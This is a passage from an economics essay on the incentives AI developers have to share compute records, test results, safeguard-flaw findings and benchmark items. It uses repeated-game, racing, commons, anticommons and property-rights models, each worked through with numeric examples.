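The threshold for sustaining honest exchange remains 0.4 if A always detects cheating, but rises to 0.57 if A catches half of it and to 0.87 if A catches a tenth. If A wrongly accused B in one round out of ten, permanent retaliation would end even an honest exchange after ten rounds on average.

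Price-fixing cartels also need to check what their members report. In the Swedish Competition Authority's *The Pros and Cons of Information Sharing* (2006), Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow examined 41 international cartels that the EU had fined. Members often exchanged written sales figures that others could check, and sometimes had a trade association verify them. AI developers could similarly have an auditor check compute totals against cloud providers' bills. Test results are harder to verify because a developer can rerun a rival's test on a released model, but not on one the rival keeps inside the company. Even if a result is correct, the rival may not have shared all its results.

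The exchange can also end if one developer has fewer results to share than the other. If B has run so few tests that its results are worth only 1.5 to A, A loses 0.5 in every round of sharing, and no discount factor makes sharing worthwhile. B would have to add money or something else that A wants. If B's results are worth 3 to A, sharing is possible but requires a discount factor of at least two-thirds.

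The hardest problem to repair is an approaching end to the race. If both developers know which round is the last, neither has a reason to share in it. Threatening to stop sharing then has no effect in the round before, and by the same logic in every earlier round. If they are unsure when the race will end, the chance that there will be no next round lowers the discount factor. A developer with a discount factor of 0.75 that sees a 50% chance of the race ending before the next round should use 0.375, which is just below the threshold. The amount a developer loses by sharing may also rise as the stakes grow. If it doubled to 4, the threshold would be 0.8. Developers that have shared successfully for years could therefore stop when the results matter most.

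### Security flaws and shared data

Companies defending against hackers face a similar choice about whether to tell each other what they learn. In a 2003 model by Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, each firm decides how much to spend on security and benefits from part of what other firms spend, if those firms share what they learn. Sharing lets a firm reach a given level of security at lower cost, but firms then spend less, so overall security may rise or fall. Without some further incentive, each firm tries to free ride on the others.

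Suppose firms A and B each want 100 units of protection, and half of what each firm learns is useful to the other. If both share, each has to produce only about 67 units, because it receives about 33 from the other. If A shares and B does not, A has to produce all 100, while B receives 50 and produces only 50. B gains by withholding because A, having received nothing, does more work that B can use.

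Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2005. In their model, firms sell competing products and set prices. Better security attracts customers, but shared information may leak and do harm. Sharing and spending on security reinforce each other, and bigger firms and firms whose products are closer substitutes gain more from sharing.

When developers exchange ways of breaking through a model's safeguards, the total amount of testing may fall if one developer's tests replace another's. If learning about a new attack makes the recipient test more, it benefits from both the shared information and the extra testing. A developer has more reason to warn a rival if it expects an accident there to scare customers away from AI in general than if it expects those customers to switch to its own model.

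Sharing data with a competitor is riskier, because data can directly improve the competitor's product. Nikita Tsoy and Nikola Konstantinov studied this in 2023, with firms that compete in quantity and use data to lower their costs. They found that firms are more willing to share when their products are less alike and when the learning task is harder. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses the same model of the market. With two firms, firm i's sales to each buyer are

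q_i = (2 − γ − 2c_i + γc_j) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ))

Here c_i is the firm's cost per unit, c_j is its rival's, and γ is how similar their products are, from 0 to 1. The firm's profit per buyer is the square of its sales.

Suppose a leader with a lot of data has a cost of 0.35 and a follower has a cost of 0.50. If they pool their data, both costs fall to 0.33. The leader's profit then rises by about 4% if the products are very different (γ = 0.1), but falls by about 25% if they are close substitutes (γ = 0.9). The leader gains from pooling only if γ is below about 0.24.

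The follower gains in both cases. With close substitutes, it gains about twice as much as the leader loses, so it could pay the leader to share and still benefit. But the two might not be able to agree on a price, because the leader would have to reveal something about its data before the follower could tell what it was worth.

Test logs resemble such data when a rival can train on them. For example, a record of a model solving hard programming problems might help a follower far more than the leader that produced it, whereas a score alone would not.

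### When rivals are racing

Competition in AI may be more like a race for a prize than like selling a product. *Information sharing in contests* (Kovenock, Morath and Münster, 2015) studies firms that can share private information before a contest, such as one in research and development. When each firm decides separately, it always does better to keep its information to itself. If the prize's value to each firm is unrelated to its value to the others, the firms may still agree as an industry to share, and they then put in less effort on average. Less effort could make a dangerous race safer, provided the firms cut back on speed and not on safety.

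*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the choice between speed and safety. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then avoids disaster with a probability equal to its chosen safety level. Surprisingly, the danger can increase when teams know more about capabilities, including their own.

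A two-team version shows how public knowledge of capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, and a team gets nothing if its rival wins. Suppose the teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that number. The leader chooses 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If both capabilities are public, the follower drops its safety level to zero in an attempt to win, and the leader can choose at most 0.1 without risking a loss. The risk of disaster rises to 90%.

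When the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, making them public lowers the risk instead. A leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.45, which leaves a 55% risk. If it also knows its rival's capability, it chooses 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%.

The average over all possible pairs also depends on how much the teams mind losing:

| What the teams know | Risk if a rival's safe win is worth nothing | Risk if it is worth half as much as one's own |
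|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Both | 67% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest because neither team knows that it is weak or in a close race. But developers test their own models constantly, so the first row doesn't apply to them. Learning the rival's progress as well (the third row compared with the second) leaves the average risk unchanged in one column and lowers it in the other. But it raises the risk whenever the teams turn out to be close, and frontier developers often are.

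Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later studied races in which a small lead makes winning more likely but not certain. They identified the same two opposing effects of revealing capabilities. Openness lowers the risk when it reveals gaps so wide that nobody needs to cut corners, and raises it when it reveals that rivals are close. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how much a small lead improves the odds of winning.

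Openness about capabilities could also help developers agree to slow down, because a developer has a reason to hurry if a rival might secretly be ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a safe pace if they can hide what their systems can do.

Gan's own model concerns a more radical kind of sharing, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. In this model, when three developers race without such sharing, each accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least 8.3%. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that threshold, and the hope of winning the prize accounts for 7.5. Another 0.5 arises because each developer counts only a third of the hazard its speed creates. With full and immediate publication, nobody can get ahead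 and each developer's work adds to one shared hazard that it counts in full, so the required reduction falls to 0.25%.

In Gan's main scenario, the three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With full publication, they would slow to the coordinated pace and take 69 months. These numbers depend on assumed risks and an assumed racing speed, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

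The result is also fragile because, as Gan points out, delayed publication brings back part of the contest. In the model, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. If publishing three months late gave a three-month head start, it would still multiply the odds by about 1.25. Developers could also keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

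Unlike capability findings, compute-use records and test scores show rivals how far a developer has got but not how to catch up, so publishing them would not end the contest. Gan similarly distinguishes publishing findings from monitoring how much computation goes to safety. A developer cannot use this model to argue that disclosing a compute total would slow the race.

### What scientists gain by sharing

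Scientists compete too, yet they publish much of what they find. The philosophers Michael Strevens and Remco Heesen offer two explanations, both of which assume that scientists want credit for themselves.

Strevens treats science as a race in which whoever makes a discovery first gets all the credit. Suppose research group A is three times as likely as group B to succeed in any given month, so it wins three times out of four. If sharing doubles both groups' speed, A still wins just as often, and the discovery comes in half the time. There is also less chance that both give up or fail. Each group would therefore sign a contract to share everything, although each would be tempted to break it.

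The argument holds only if sharing speeds up everyone equally. If B uses A's notes to reach A's speed, but A learns nothing from B's, A's chance of winning drops from 75% to 50%. A leading AI developer would probably expect something like this and refuse to sign. It might still agree to share only safety findings, which usually do little to change who wins. But some safety findings also make models more capable, and sharing those could change who wins. For example, a method for stopping a model from making things up also makes it a better product for customers.

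In Heesen's model, a project has several stages, and scientists get credit for each stage when they publish it, without needing a contract. But a scientist who publishes a stage loses a head start on the next stage.

Take two equally fast scientists and a project with two equally hard stages, worth credits of c₁ and c₂. Ann finishes the first stage. If she publishes, she gets c₁ and has an even chance at the second, for a total of c₁ + c₂/2. If she keeps quiet, she has an even chance of finishing the second stage before her rival finishes the first, and then gets all the credit. Otherwise her rival publishes the first stage, and they compete for the second on equal terms. Her expected credit is c₁/2 + 3c₂/4. Publishing is better if

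c₁ > c₂/2

If the two stages carry equal credit, Ann should publish. If the last stage carries 90% of the credit, she expects 55% of the total by publishing and about 73% by keeping quiet.

Most of the money in AI comes from selling a finished model, so Strevens's race seems the better description of a developer's commercial work. Heesen's model fits some evaluation research, because a team that publishes a good test can win recognition at once, even if its company never earns anything from it. Describing how a budget was split between failed experiments brings little recognition. This may be one reason developers publish papers on testing methods but not breakdowns of their compute use.

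### Which records are safer to exchange

The models give different results for sharing in general, but similar results for a particular record once we specify what a rival could do with it.

| Record | What a rival could do with it | Safer to exchange when |
|---|---|---|
| Compute total for a released model | Judge the developer's costs and progress | Rivals can already estimate it, and it does not reveal a close race |
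| Breakdown of research computation | Skip experiments and lower its own costs | Both sides have as much to teach, and their products differ |
| Planned computing capacity | Adjust its own expansion | Rarely, because it can help firms coordinate |
| Headline ability scores | See how close the race is | They are already public |
| Flaws in safeguards and methods for danger tests | Find and fix similar problems | The recipient will fix them and cannot use them to improve its model's abilities |
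| Full test logs | Copy methods or train on successful attempts | An auditor can remove the parts that teach a model new abilities |

Information about flaws in safeguards is the most promising kind for rivals to share. It has little effect on the race between developers, a rival can usually check a reported flaw on its own model, and an accident at one company can hurt the others. The main obstacle is free riding, which repeated exchange can contain while the race is still far from over.

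Among compute records, a total for an older model is the safest to share. Rivals can learn about past costs from it but little about who is ahead now, and an auditor can check it. Combining several developers' totals would make the figure safer. Vives rates the risk of collusion as low for exchanges of aggregate data, medium for individual cost data, and high for private talk about future plans. But the aggregate would be less useful to a developer that wanted to know whether a particular rival was about to overtake it.

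## Checking which parts behave as a common-pool resource

Free riding leads to a shortage of shared records. Economists have also studied the opposite failure, in which people deplete a shared resource. Both are called the commons problem, but they need different remedies, and developers can overuse only some of the things they might share.

### Overfishing, overgrazing and Ostrom's reply

The economist Scott Gordon surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island in Canada, where the numbers of lobster traps and fishermen had grown but the catch had not. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) traced overfishing to the sea yielding no economic rent, or income beyond the cost of fishing.

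Suppose a single boat catches 10 tonnes a week, and each additional boat lowers the catch of every boat by 1 tonne. Running a boat costs the equivalent of 2 tonnes a week. Five boats catch 6 tonnes each and make a combined profit of 20. A sixth boat would catch 5 tonnes and make a profit of 3, so its owner joins, although the combined profit falls to 18. Boats keep joining until there are nine, each catching 2 tonnes and making no profit. Together they catch 18 tonnes, compared with 30 for five boats.

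In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) made the same argument about a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gets everything it sells for but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. If the animal is worth 1 and does damage of 2, spread evenly over ten herdsmen, its owner gains 0.8 and the group as a whole loses 1. Hardin thought people had to divide such resources into private property, ration entry, or accept what he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and fines.

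Gordon's fishery and Hardin's pasture were open to anyone. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* that many real shared resources are not. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes how she documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users limit membership and make their own rules. Many of these arrangements have lasted for centuries.

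Ostrom and her colleagues also tested the theory in the laboratory. They gave eight people tokens to divide between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less as use increased. The group would have earned most by putting 36 tokens into the shared resource. Theory predicted that self-interested players would put in 64, and players who could not talk to each other put in even more. Players who could talk face to face often agreed on a limit and kept to it. Groups that also adopted their own system of fines earned 90% of the best possible total. The players learned the group's total use after every round, so they noticed when somebody had broken the agreement. Developers that share a test would similarly need someone to tell them how much the group had used it.

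### Records that readers cannot use up

The common-pool model does not fit records directly because they are non-rival. Too few developers may contribute records, whether they are published or exchanged only within a club.

Suppose there are four developers. Publishing a record costs its developer 3 and gives each of the four, itself included, a benefit of 2. The developer loses 1 by publishing, although the group gains 5. Its choice looks like this:

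| Other developers that publish | Its payoff if it publishes | Its payoff if it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 2 |
| Two | 3 | 4 |
| Three | 5 | 6 |

Withholding is always better by 1, so nobody publishes and everyone gets 0, although each could have had 5.

A club can change this by showing its records only to contributors. A developer that withholds then gets 0 whatever the others do, so it gains by contributing if it expects at least one other developer to contribute. But researchers, customers and smaller companies outside the club cannot see the records, and the club has to stop members from passing them on.

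A single developer may also gain enough from publishing to do so without a club. If the largest of the four gains 4 from its own publication instead of 2, it comes out 1 ahead even if the others contribute nothing. This could happen with a method for finding dangerous flaws, because the company with the most customers may lose the most if an accident at a rival turns people against AI.

The club solution suits evaluation methods better than compute totals, because other developers can use a good method, while demand for compute totals comes mainly from outside the industry. Suppose that when a developer discloses a total, it loses 1, each of the four developers gains 0.1, and governments and researchers gain 5. Society gains 4.4 overall, but the developers as a group lose 0.6. They have no reason to form a club for such records, however much they trust each other, so the incentive would have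 to come from outside, for instance from a law or investors.

### What can run out

A test can become less informative with repeated use, whereas reading a record does not use it up. A developer might run its model on a set of unseen items, adjust the model based on the score, and run the set again. After enough rounds, the model fits the peculiarities of those items, and its score becomes a worse indicator of how it would do on new ones.

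Suppose four developers share a test set, and each chooses its number of uses, q. Each use is worth 1 − Q/100, where Q is the total number of uses by all four. A developer therefore gets

q × (1 − Q/100)

If a developer makes q of the Q total uses, one more use brings it 1 − Q/100 but lowers the combined value of its existing uses by q/100. The developer stops adding uses when the gain equals the loss. With four identical developers, Q is 4q, so each makes 20 uses. Together they make 80 uses worth 0.2 each, for a total value of 16. The highest possible total value is 25, from 50 uses worth 0.5 each.

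Each developer overuses the set because it ignores the wear it causes for the other three. Nine developers would use the set 90 times in total, and those uses together would be worth only 9. As the number of developers grows, the value of the test approaches zero, as profit does in Gordon's fishery.

A quota of 12.5 uses each would raise every developer's value from 4 to 6.25. But if three developers kept to the quota, the fourth would do best with about 31 uses, which would raise its value to 9.8 and lower the others' to 3.9. Because each developer has this incentive to exceed the quota, somebody has to count the uses.

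A fee of 0.375 per use would also bring the total down to 50. But each developer would keep only about 1.6 after paying the fee, compared with 4 when use was free. Developers would probably resist the fee unless the money came back to them, for example as new test items.

In the formula, a test wears out gradually, but a leak can spoil it at once. If each member independently has a 5% chance of leaking the items in a given year, a pool of four has a 19% chance of at least one leak, and a pool of ten has a 40% chance. A larger pool can spread the cost of writing items over more members, but the items are more likely to leak.

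Evaluators' time is rival too, since an expert who spends a week on one company's logs cannot spend it on another's. An independent evaluator can turn work away or charge for it, which makes its time a private good. That time becomes a common-pool resource only if the evaluator must accept all the work it is sent, as a public body might. A developer could then delay other developers' reviews by sending far more logs than anyone needs.

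Public trust is closer to Hardin's pasture, because no developer can keep others from drawing on it. Suppose a developer gains 5 in sales by exaggerating how safe its model is, but each of the four developers loses 2 in sales when the truth comes out. The developer that exaggerated still gains 3 overall, while the four together lose 3. This example depends on distrust spreading from one company to the rest. If customers move to a more honest rival instead, the company that exaggerated bears most of the loss.

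### How test items leak into training data

Recent evidence suggests that contamination is seriously depleting the supply of unseen test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks, standard test sets that many developers use. Some base models, which have been through only the first phase of training, reproduced complete questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, some models' scores dropped substantially and the ranking changed.

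The problem dates back to at least 2023. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites Meta's report from that year on its Llama 2 model, which found contamination, some of it severe, in more than 16% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. *MMBench-Live* also cites controlled experiments from 2025 in which even limited contamination could inflate scores significantly, and larger models benefited more. If that holds generally, leaked tests inflate frontier developers' scores the most.

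Leaked test questions might reverse the ranking of two models. For example, a model that can solve 60% of new questions would score 66.4% if 16% of the test had leaked and it got all of those questions right. It would rank above a rival that scored 63% without having seen any of the questions, although the rival is better at new problems.

Giving no credit for the leaked questions would cut the first model's score to 50.4%, which understates its ability because it could have solved some of them anyway. Leaving those questions out gives the right score, 60%, if they are as hard as the rest. Zero credit makes more sense as a penalty or as a lower bound on the model's ability.

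Most of this leakage can happen without anyone running the test too often, because people post test items online and developers collect online text for training. Hardin's account of pollution fits this better than his account of the pasture. A factory owner dumps waste when his own share of the damage is smaller than the cost of cleaning up the waste. A developer that filters test items out of its training data does all the work, while everyone who relies on the test benefits. The developer has even less incentive to filter than the factory owner has to clean up, because filtering may also lower its own score.

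The test's owner can slow leaks by keeping some questions private and running them itself, so that developers see only their scores. Outsiders must then trust the owner about the quality of those questions. If the owner sends the questions to a model on the developer's own computers, the developer's logs may still record them.

The owner can also meter access by limiting the number of runs or charging for them, as in the example above. Metering limits how closely developers can tune their models to the test, but it cannot make items secret again once they are public.

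Renewal replaces old items with new ones that models cannot have seen in training. *MMBench-Live* takes this approach for models that handle both images and text. New items may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the owner needs to test the same models on some items from both sets before comparing scores across years. Someone also has to keep writing new items. If a new set costs its author 3 and gives each of four developers 2, renewal faces the same shortage of contributors as published records do.

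*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls for developers to routinely report how they removed test items from their training data. But outsiders could not check these reports without access to that data.

### Applying Ostrom's principles to a shared pool

Ostrom looked for specific rules that distinguished lasting commons from failed ones, but the rules varied too much. She instead identified eight broader regularities, which she called design principles. The table applies them to a hypothetical pool in which developers share test items and results.

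| Ostrom's principle | What it would mean for the pool | How much secrecy gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Members know who may use the pool and which items and results belong in it | A great deal: outsiders don't know which tests a developer has run |
| Fair and suitable rules | Members that take more also contribute more, and the rules suit each kind of test | A great deal: a member can hold back its most useful or alarming results |
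| A say for those affected | Members can change the rules | Little |
| Monitoring | Someone accountable to members counts uses and looks for leaks | A great deal: training data and internal tests are private |
| Graduated sanctions | A first offence brings a warning, and later ones bring suspension or expulsion | A great deal: the pool needs proof of an offence |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A reviewer can rule quickly on a contested score | Some: the reviewer needs to see confidential logs |
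| Official recognition | Governments accept the members' right to run the pool | Some: private dealings between rivals may worry competition authorities |
| Nested layers | Specialist groups run the biology and cyber tests under common rules | Little |

A 2009 review of more than 100 studies found that about two-thirds supported the principles. Those studies concerned natural resources, whose users can often watch each other, as when a farmer sees a neighbour opening an irrigation gate at night. AI developers cannot see whether a rival has trained on a test.

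A pool can detect some cheating without seeing the training data. Suppose it tests a model on 100 old items and 100 new ones of equal difficulty, and the model solves 80 of the old but only 60 of the new. The standard deviation of the gap from chance alone is 6 or 7 points, so a 20-point gap is good evidence that the model was trained on the old items or that its developer tuned it to them. Chance could easily produce a gap of 5. Results from other members' models can show whether the two sets are equally difficult.

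Results that a member leaves out are harder to detect. The pool could ask members to register tests before running them, so that others could see when a result was missing. But a member could still run a test privately first and register it only if the result looked good.

In the simplest model of repeated exchange between two developers, the sanction is a threat to stop sharing for good. Ostrom and her colleagues found no case in which users of a real common-pool resource punished each other that way. Successful groups began with small penalties and raised them for repeat offenders, which also limits the harm from a false accusation. Garrido-Merchán finds that arrangements for sharing AI resources have few penalties short of exclusion.

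Even exclusion is a weak penalty if the pool never changes, because an excluded developer keeps everything it has copied, whereas a fisherman who loses his licence can no longer fish. Regularly adding new test items strengthens the penalty, since an excluded developer would not receive them, and also protects the test from contamination.

### Why people contribute to existing pools

Existing collections work best where contributors have their own reasons to take part. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the MLPerf tests of how quickly computer systems train and run AI models. Chip makers and cloud companies submit results under common rules because a good result helps them sell hardware. The results provide some information about computing, but only for standard tasks, so they do not show how much computation a developer used for its own flagship model. MLCommons also runs a safety test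 called AILuminate and keeps the official prompts hidden.

HELM, a project at Stanford University, relies less on developers' goodwill. Its researchers run many companies' models on the same tests and publish the prompts and the models' answers. The researchers gain academic recognition, and developers have to do little more than make their models available. Publishing the prompts lets others check the work, but it also lets anyone collecting training data copy the prompts.

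The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, has developed a shared format for evaluation results so that people using different testing software can add their findings to one collection. This saves contributors effort. In the example of the four developers, publishing would be worthwhile even for a developer acting alone if the cost fell from 3 to below 2. But a format cannot remove the cost of helping rivals or inviting lawsuits, which is probably most of the cost of publishing an alarming result. The format should therefore do more for academics and routine ability scores than for frontier developers' danger tests.

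### Whether AI's resources form a commons

Garrido-Merchán extends the idea of a commons to five layers of AI resources: data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. He rates how well existing institutions meet each of Ostrom's eight principles in each layer, giving 40 ratings on a four-point scale. Graduated sanctions get the weakest ratings. Evaluation does well on voluntary contributions and nested organisation, but poorly on sanctions and on sharing the benefits.

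The grid is a useful checklist for anyone designing a pool. A group with a shared format and many volunteers can see that it still lacks a way to deal with members who cheat. The ratings are Garrido-Merchán's own judgement, and he describes them as a map and not a measurement. His compute layer concerns shared access to chips, and it includes compute-use records only as a way to monitor that layer. The grid is therefore of little help to someone who wants a developer to disclose its training compute.

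His reason for calling benchmarks a commons is open to question. He accepts that copying a benchmark takes nothing from others, but argues that its upkeep uses scarce labour and that a neglected benchmark becomes contaminated. That is true, but other public goods, such as street lamps, also need upkeep. By this standard almost every public good would be a commons, and the term would no longer distinguish overuse from undersupply. The difference matters in practice because limiting the number of readers does not help a benchmark that lacks a maintainer, and developers can still tune their models to a benchmark after a maintainer is hired.

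Garrido-Merchán also claims that lasting AI commons combine several layers, because each layer supplies what the others lack. A group that shares data, for example, also needs computing power to use it. This is plausible, but he does not compare how long different arrangements survived. One of his main examples, the collaboration that built the language model BLOOM, published its model only in 2022, so it has a much shorter record than Ostrom's irrigation systems.

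A more political objection is that "commons" suggests a community of equals. Garrido-Merchán partly accepts this objection and warns of openwashing, in which a company opens one part of its system while keeping control of the rest. He also argues that rich companies benefit most from shared benchmarks and contribute least to their upkeep. In the earlier example, by contrast, the largest developer published because it had the most at stake. A large developer may well pay for a test that prevents accidents across the industry, but it has less reason to maintain a benchmark that others will keep up anyway.

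*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) explains why openness may favour the powerful. Because copying costs almost nothing, competition pushes the price of information towards zero. The people who produce it then earn little, while those who can collect and process it capture most of its value. The paper discusses journalists, researchers and artists, but people who write test items are in a similar position. A university group may spend a year writing a test that a frontier developer then uses to improve and advertise its product.

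Unequal size also affects who sets a pool's rules. Suppose that a large developer's results are worth 4 to every other member, and those of three small developers are worth 1 each. A small member receives 6 from the pool, but would receive only 2 if the large developer left. The large developer would therefore get its way even if each member had one vote. Small members would accept any rule that kept the large developer in the pool and reduced their own benefit by less than 4, perhaps including one that let the large developer withhold its worst results.

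Ostrom held that most people affected by the rules should be able to help change them, but her principles do not settle who should vote. In a fishery, the people affected are mainly those who fish, but a dangerous AI model can harm people who have never used one. A pool governed only by developers could satisfy its members and still withhold the information the public most needs. It would still be a commons under Garrido-Merchán's definition, which requires only that a defined community manage the resource under its own rules.

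Vincent and colleagues propose that producers of information bargain together over how AI companies use their work, with reporting requirements among the terms. Test writers have leverage as long as their test items stay hidden. They could refuse to test a developer's model unless the developer disclosed how many versions it had tried and agreed to publish the result, whatever it was. The developer could write its own test instead, so the bargain depends on customers or regulators valuing the independent one.

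## Deciding who owns the records and on what terms they are shared

A developer, like a test writer, can bargain over its records only while it controls who sees them. Property-rights economics studies how people gain such control, when they trade it, and why some worthwhile trades never happen.

### When rights are worth the trouble

People have to agree on property rights, watch for violations and enforce them. Demsetz (1967) argued in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* that these rights develop when making people take account of their effects on others becomes worth that effort.

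His main example is hunting by the Montagnais, who lived around Quebec. In the 1630s they hunted mostly for food, and families had no private land. Every successful hunt left less game for the next hunter, but the effect was too small to matter. The fur trade then made beavers valuable, and people hunted far more of them. By the early eighteenth century, families were claiming their own hunting territories, which gave them a reason to let the animals recover. The peoples of the southwestern plains developed no such rights. Their animals were worth less to traders and roamed too widely to keep on one family's land.

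Knowledge of how to build a leading model has also become more valuable, and guarding a file costs less than guarding a forest. Demsetz's theory therefore fits the secrecy that OpenAI adopted with GPT-4. But hunting territories protected beavers from overhunting, whereas reading a record does not deplete it. Exclusive rights in a record are therefore useful only if they encourage someone to produce it.

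That argument is strong for test items, which someone has to be paid to write, but weak for compute-use records. Developers already keep those records to control their own spending, and would keep doing so even if they had to show them to others.

### Bargaining over a record

Suppose releasing a record would cost a developer 6 and a buyer values it at 10. Any price between 6 and 10 leaves both better off, so they trade.

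If the buyer instead has a legal right to see the record, the developer would pay up to 6 to keep it hidden, but the buyer would want at least 10 to give up the right. The record is released in both cases, and only the payments differ. Demsetz credits this result to Ronald Coase's 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost*. If rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, resources end up in the same use whoever owned them first, unless who owns them affects people's wealth enough to change what they want.

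Bargaining always costs something, and McChesney (2004), in *What'd I Say?*, stresses that Coase was drawing attention to these costs. The trade above creates a gain of 4, so it falls through if lawyers, negotiations and enforcement cost more than that. Whether the record is shared then depends on who holds the right at the start, since it stays secret if the developer does and comes out if the buyer does.

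Bargaining costs grow with the number of buyers. Suppose 20 researchers each value the record at 0.5, again 10 in total, and a separate agreement with each costs 0.25. The agreements then cost 5, which is more than the gain. Each researcher would also prefer to let the others pay, since a published record is free to everyone. Bargaining therefore works much better for a confidential deal with one large customer than for publication.

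A further problem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in 1962, is that buyers cannot tell what information is worth before seeing it and have no need to pay once they have seen it. Vincent and colleagues connect this paradox with adverse selection, in which buyers' doubts drive good sellers out of a market.

For example, a developer might offer to sell a rival its method for finding flaws in safeguards. If half of such methods are worth 10 and half are worth nothing, a rival that cannot tell them apart will pay at most 5, the average value. An owner who would lose 6 by sharing a good method won't sell it at that price. The rival then realises that only worthless methods are on offer and pays nothing.

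A developer selling a testing method to a rival could have an intermediary try it on the rival's model and report how many flaws it found, without explaining how it works. The seller could also agree to be paid by results. Compute totals are easier to sell in this respect, because the buyer knows in advance what the number will describe and only needs to know whether it is true. An auditor can check that, and technical methods can prove some claims without revealing the confidential information behind them.

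These obstacles do not prevent all trade in information. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) documents deals for training data from 2020 to 2025, with prices reaching hundreds of millions of dollars. But AI companies buy training data to improve products they can sell. The people who most want compute totals and safety-test results are often researchers and journalists, who can't pay nearly as much.

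### When several owners can each refuse

Clear ownership can also make matters worse if there are too many owners. In 1998 the legal scholar Michael Heller described the tragedy of the anticommons, in which a resource is underused because several owners can each block its use. He was writing about Russia's difficult move from socialist to market institutions.

Buchanan and Yoon modeled the idea formally in *Symmetric Tragedies* (2000). They imagined a car park where drivers need a green permit from one owner and a red permit from another. Each owner sets a price without considering that a higher price also reduces the other owner's sales.

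The same reasoning applies to a set of test logs. Let the number of people who want to use them be 100 − P, where P is the total price. A single owner earns the most by charging 50, which sells 50 uses. Now suppose that four owners must all give permission. If the other three charge 60 between them, the fourth earns

P₄ × (100 − 60 − P₄)

This is highest when P₄ is 20. All four owners reason alike, so the total price is 80 and they sell only 20 uses.

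| Who controls the logs | Total price | Uses | Owners' income | Total benefit to users and owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| One owner | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 3,750 |
| Four owners | 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 1,800 |

Even the owners lose from having four vetoes, since each earns 400 instead of 625, an equal share of what a single owner would earn. They would earn more by selling all four permissions together at one price.

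Underuse in an anticommons mirrors the overuse of an unowned resource. When four developers shared a test set that wore out, they used it 80 times, although 50 uses would have been best. When four developers can each veto use, the set is used 20 times, which is 30 too few instead of 30 too many. Both cases lose 36% of the value. Buchanan and Yoon show that the symmetry is exact only if the relationship between price and use is linear.

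Logs do not wear out with use, so the best number of uses is 100. Even one owner who charges for access keeps out half the people who could benefit, and additional owners make this underuse worse.

An anticommons may be easier to fix than an overused commons because, as Buchanan and Yoon note, there are usually fewer owners than potential users. Parisi, Schulz and Depoorter, in *Symmetry and Asymmetry in Property*, also find that the two problems involve different bargaining costs. But the model assumes that every owner will accept some price, and a company that fears a lawsuit may refuse any offer.

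### Who can say no

How many parties can block a developer from sharing a record depends on the record. The developer may need consent from its cloud provider, the author of a test, a contractor who ran the test, or a person described in the data.

| Record | Who usually controls it | Who else might object |
|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | Developer | Cloud provider, if the figure reveals confidential details of its service |
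| Bills and chip-hours | Developer and cloud provider | Either of them, if the other wants to publish |
| Test items and answers | Test author, or whoever paid for them | Contractors who kept rights in their questions |
| Logs of an outside test | Developer and evaluator | Test author, if the logs repeat the items; data subjects, if they include real people's messages |
| Scores | Whoever ran the test | Developer, if the contract lets it approve publication |

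A developer can usually publish a compute total without asking anyone, or after asking only its cloud provider, so the anticommons, in which several owners can each block sharing, is a poor explanation for why so few developers do. It could be a large part of why developers rarely share logs, which may need four permissions. A developer could reduce the number it must seek later by getting permission to publish when it signs each contract, before anyone knows whether the results will be embarrassing.

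### Why secrecy keeps its legal value

A trade secret is information that the law protects because it is valuable, not generally known and reasonably guarded. The older American definition, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), includes any compilation of information that gives a business an advantage over competitors who lack it. A breakdown of research computation should qualify easily, but the total computation used for a two-year-old model may not, because a competitor could do little with that figure.

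A patent holder receives a temporary monopoly in return for publishing an invention, whereas a trade secret is protected only while its owner keeps it secret. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that owners lose their property right if they disclose the information to people who have no duty to keep it confidential.

A developer has a reason to delay publishing a record even when it doubts that the record is valuable. Suppose that publishing would bring a benefit of 3, but there is a 10% chance that the record contains something worth 50 as a secret. Publishing now has an expected value of 3 − 5, or −2. If the developer waits until it knows what the record contains, it can publish in the 90% of cases where there is no valuable secret, for an expected value of 2.7. A company with thousands of records may never check which ones it could publish without losing a valuable secret.

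A developer can avoid this loss and keep its trade secret by showing its logs only to evaluators who have signed a confidentiality agreement. The law therefore makes limited disclosure safer than publication, although a leak can still destroy the secret, even if the developer later wins damages.

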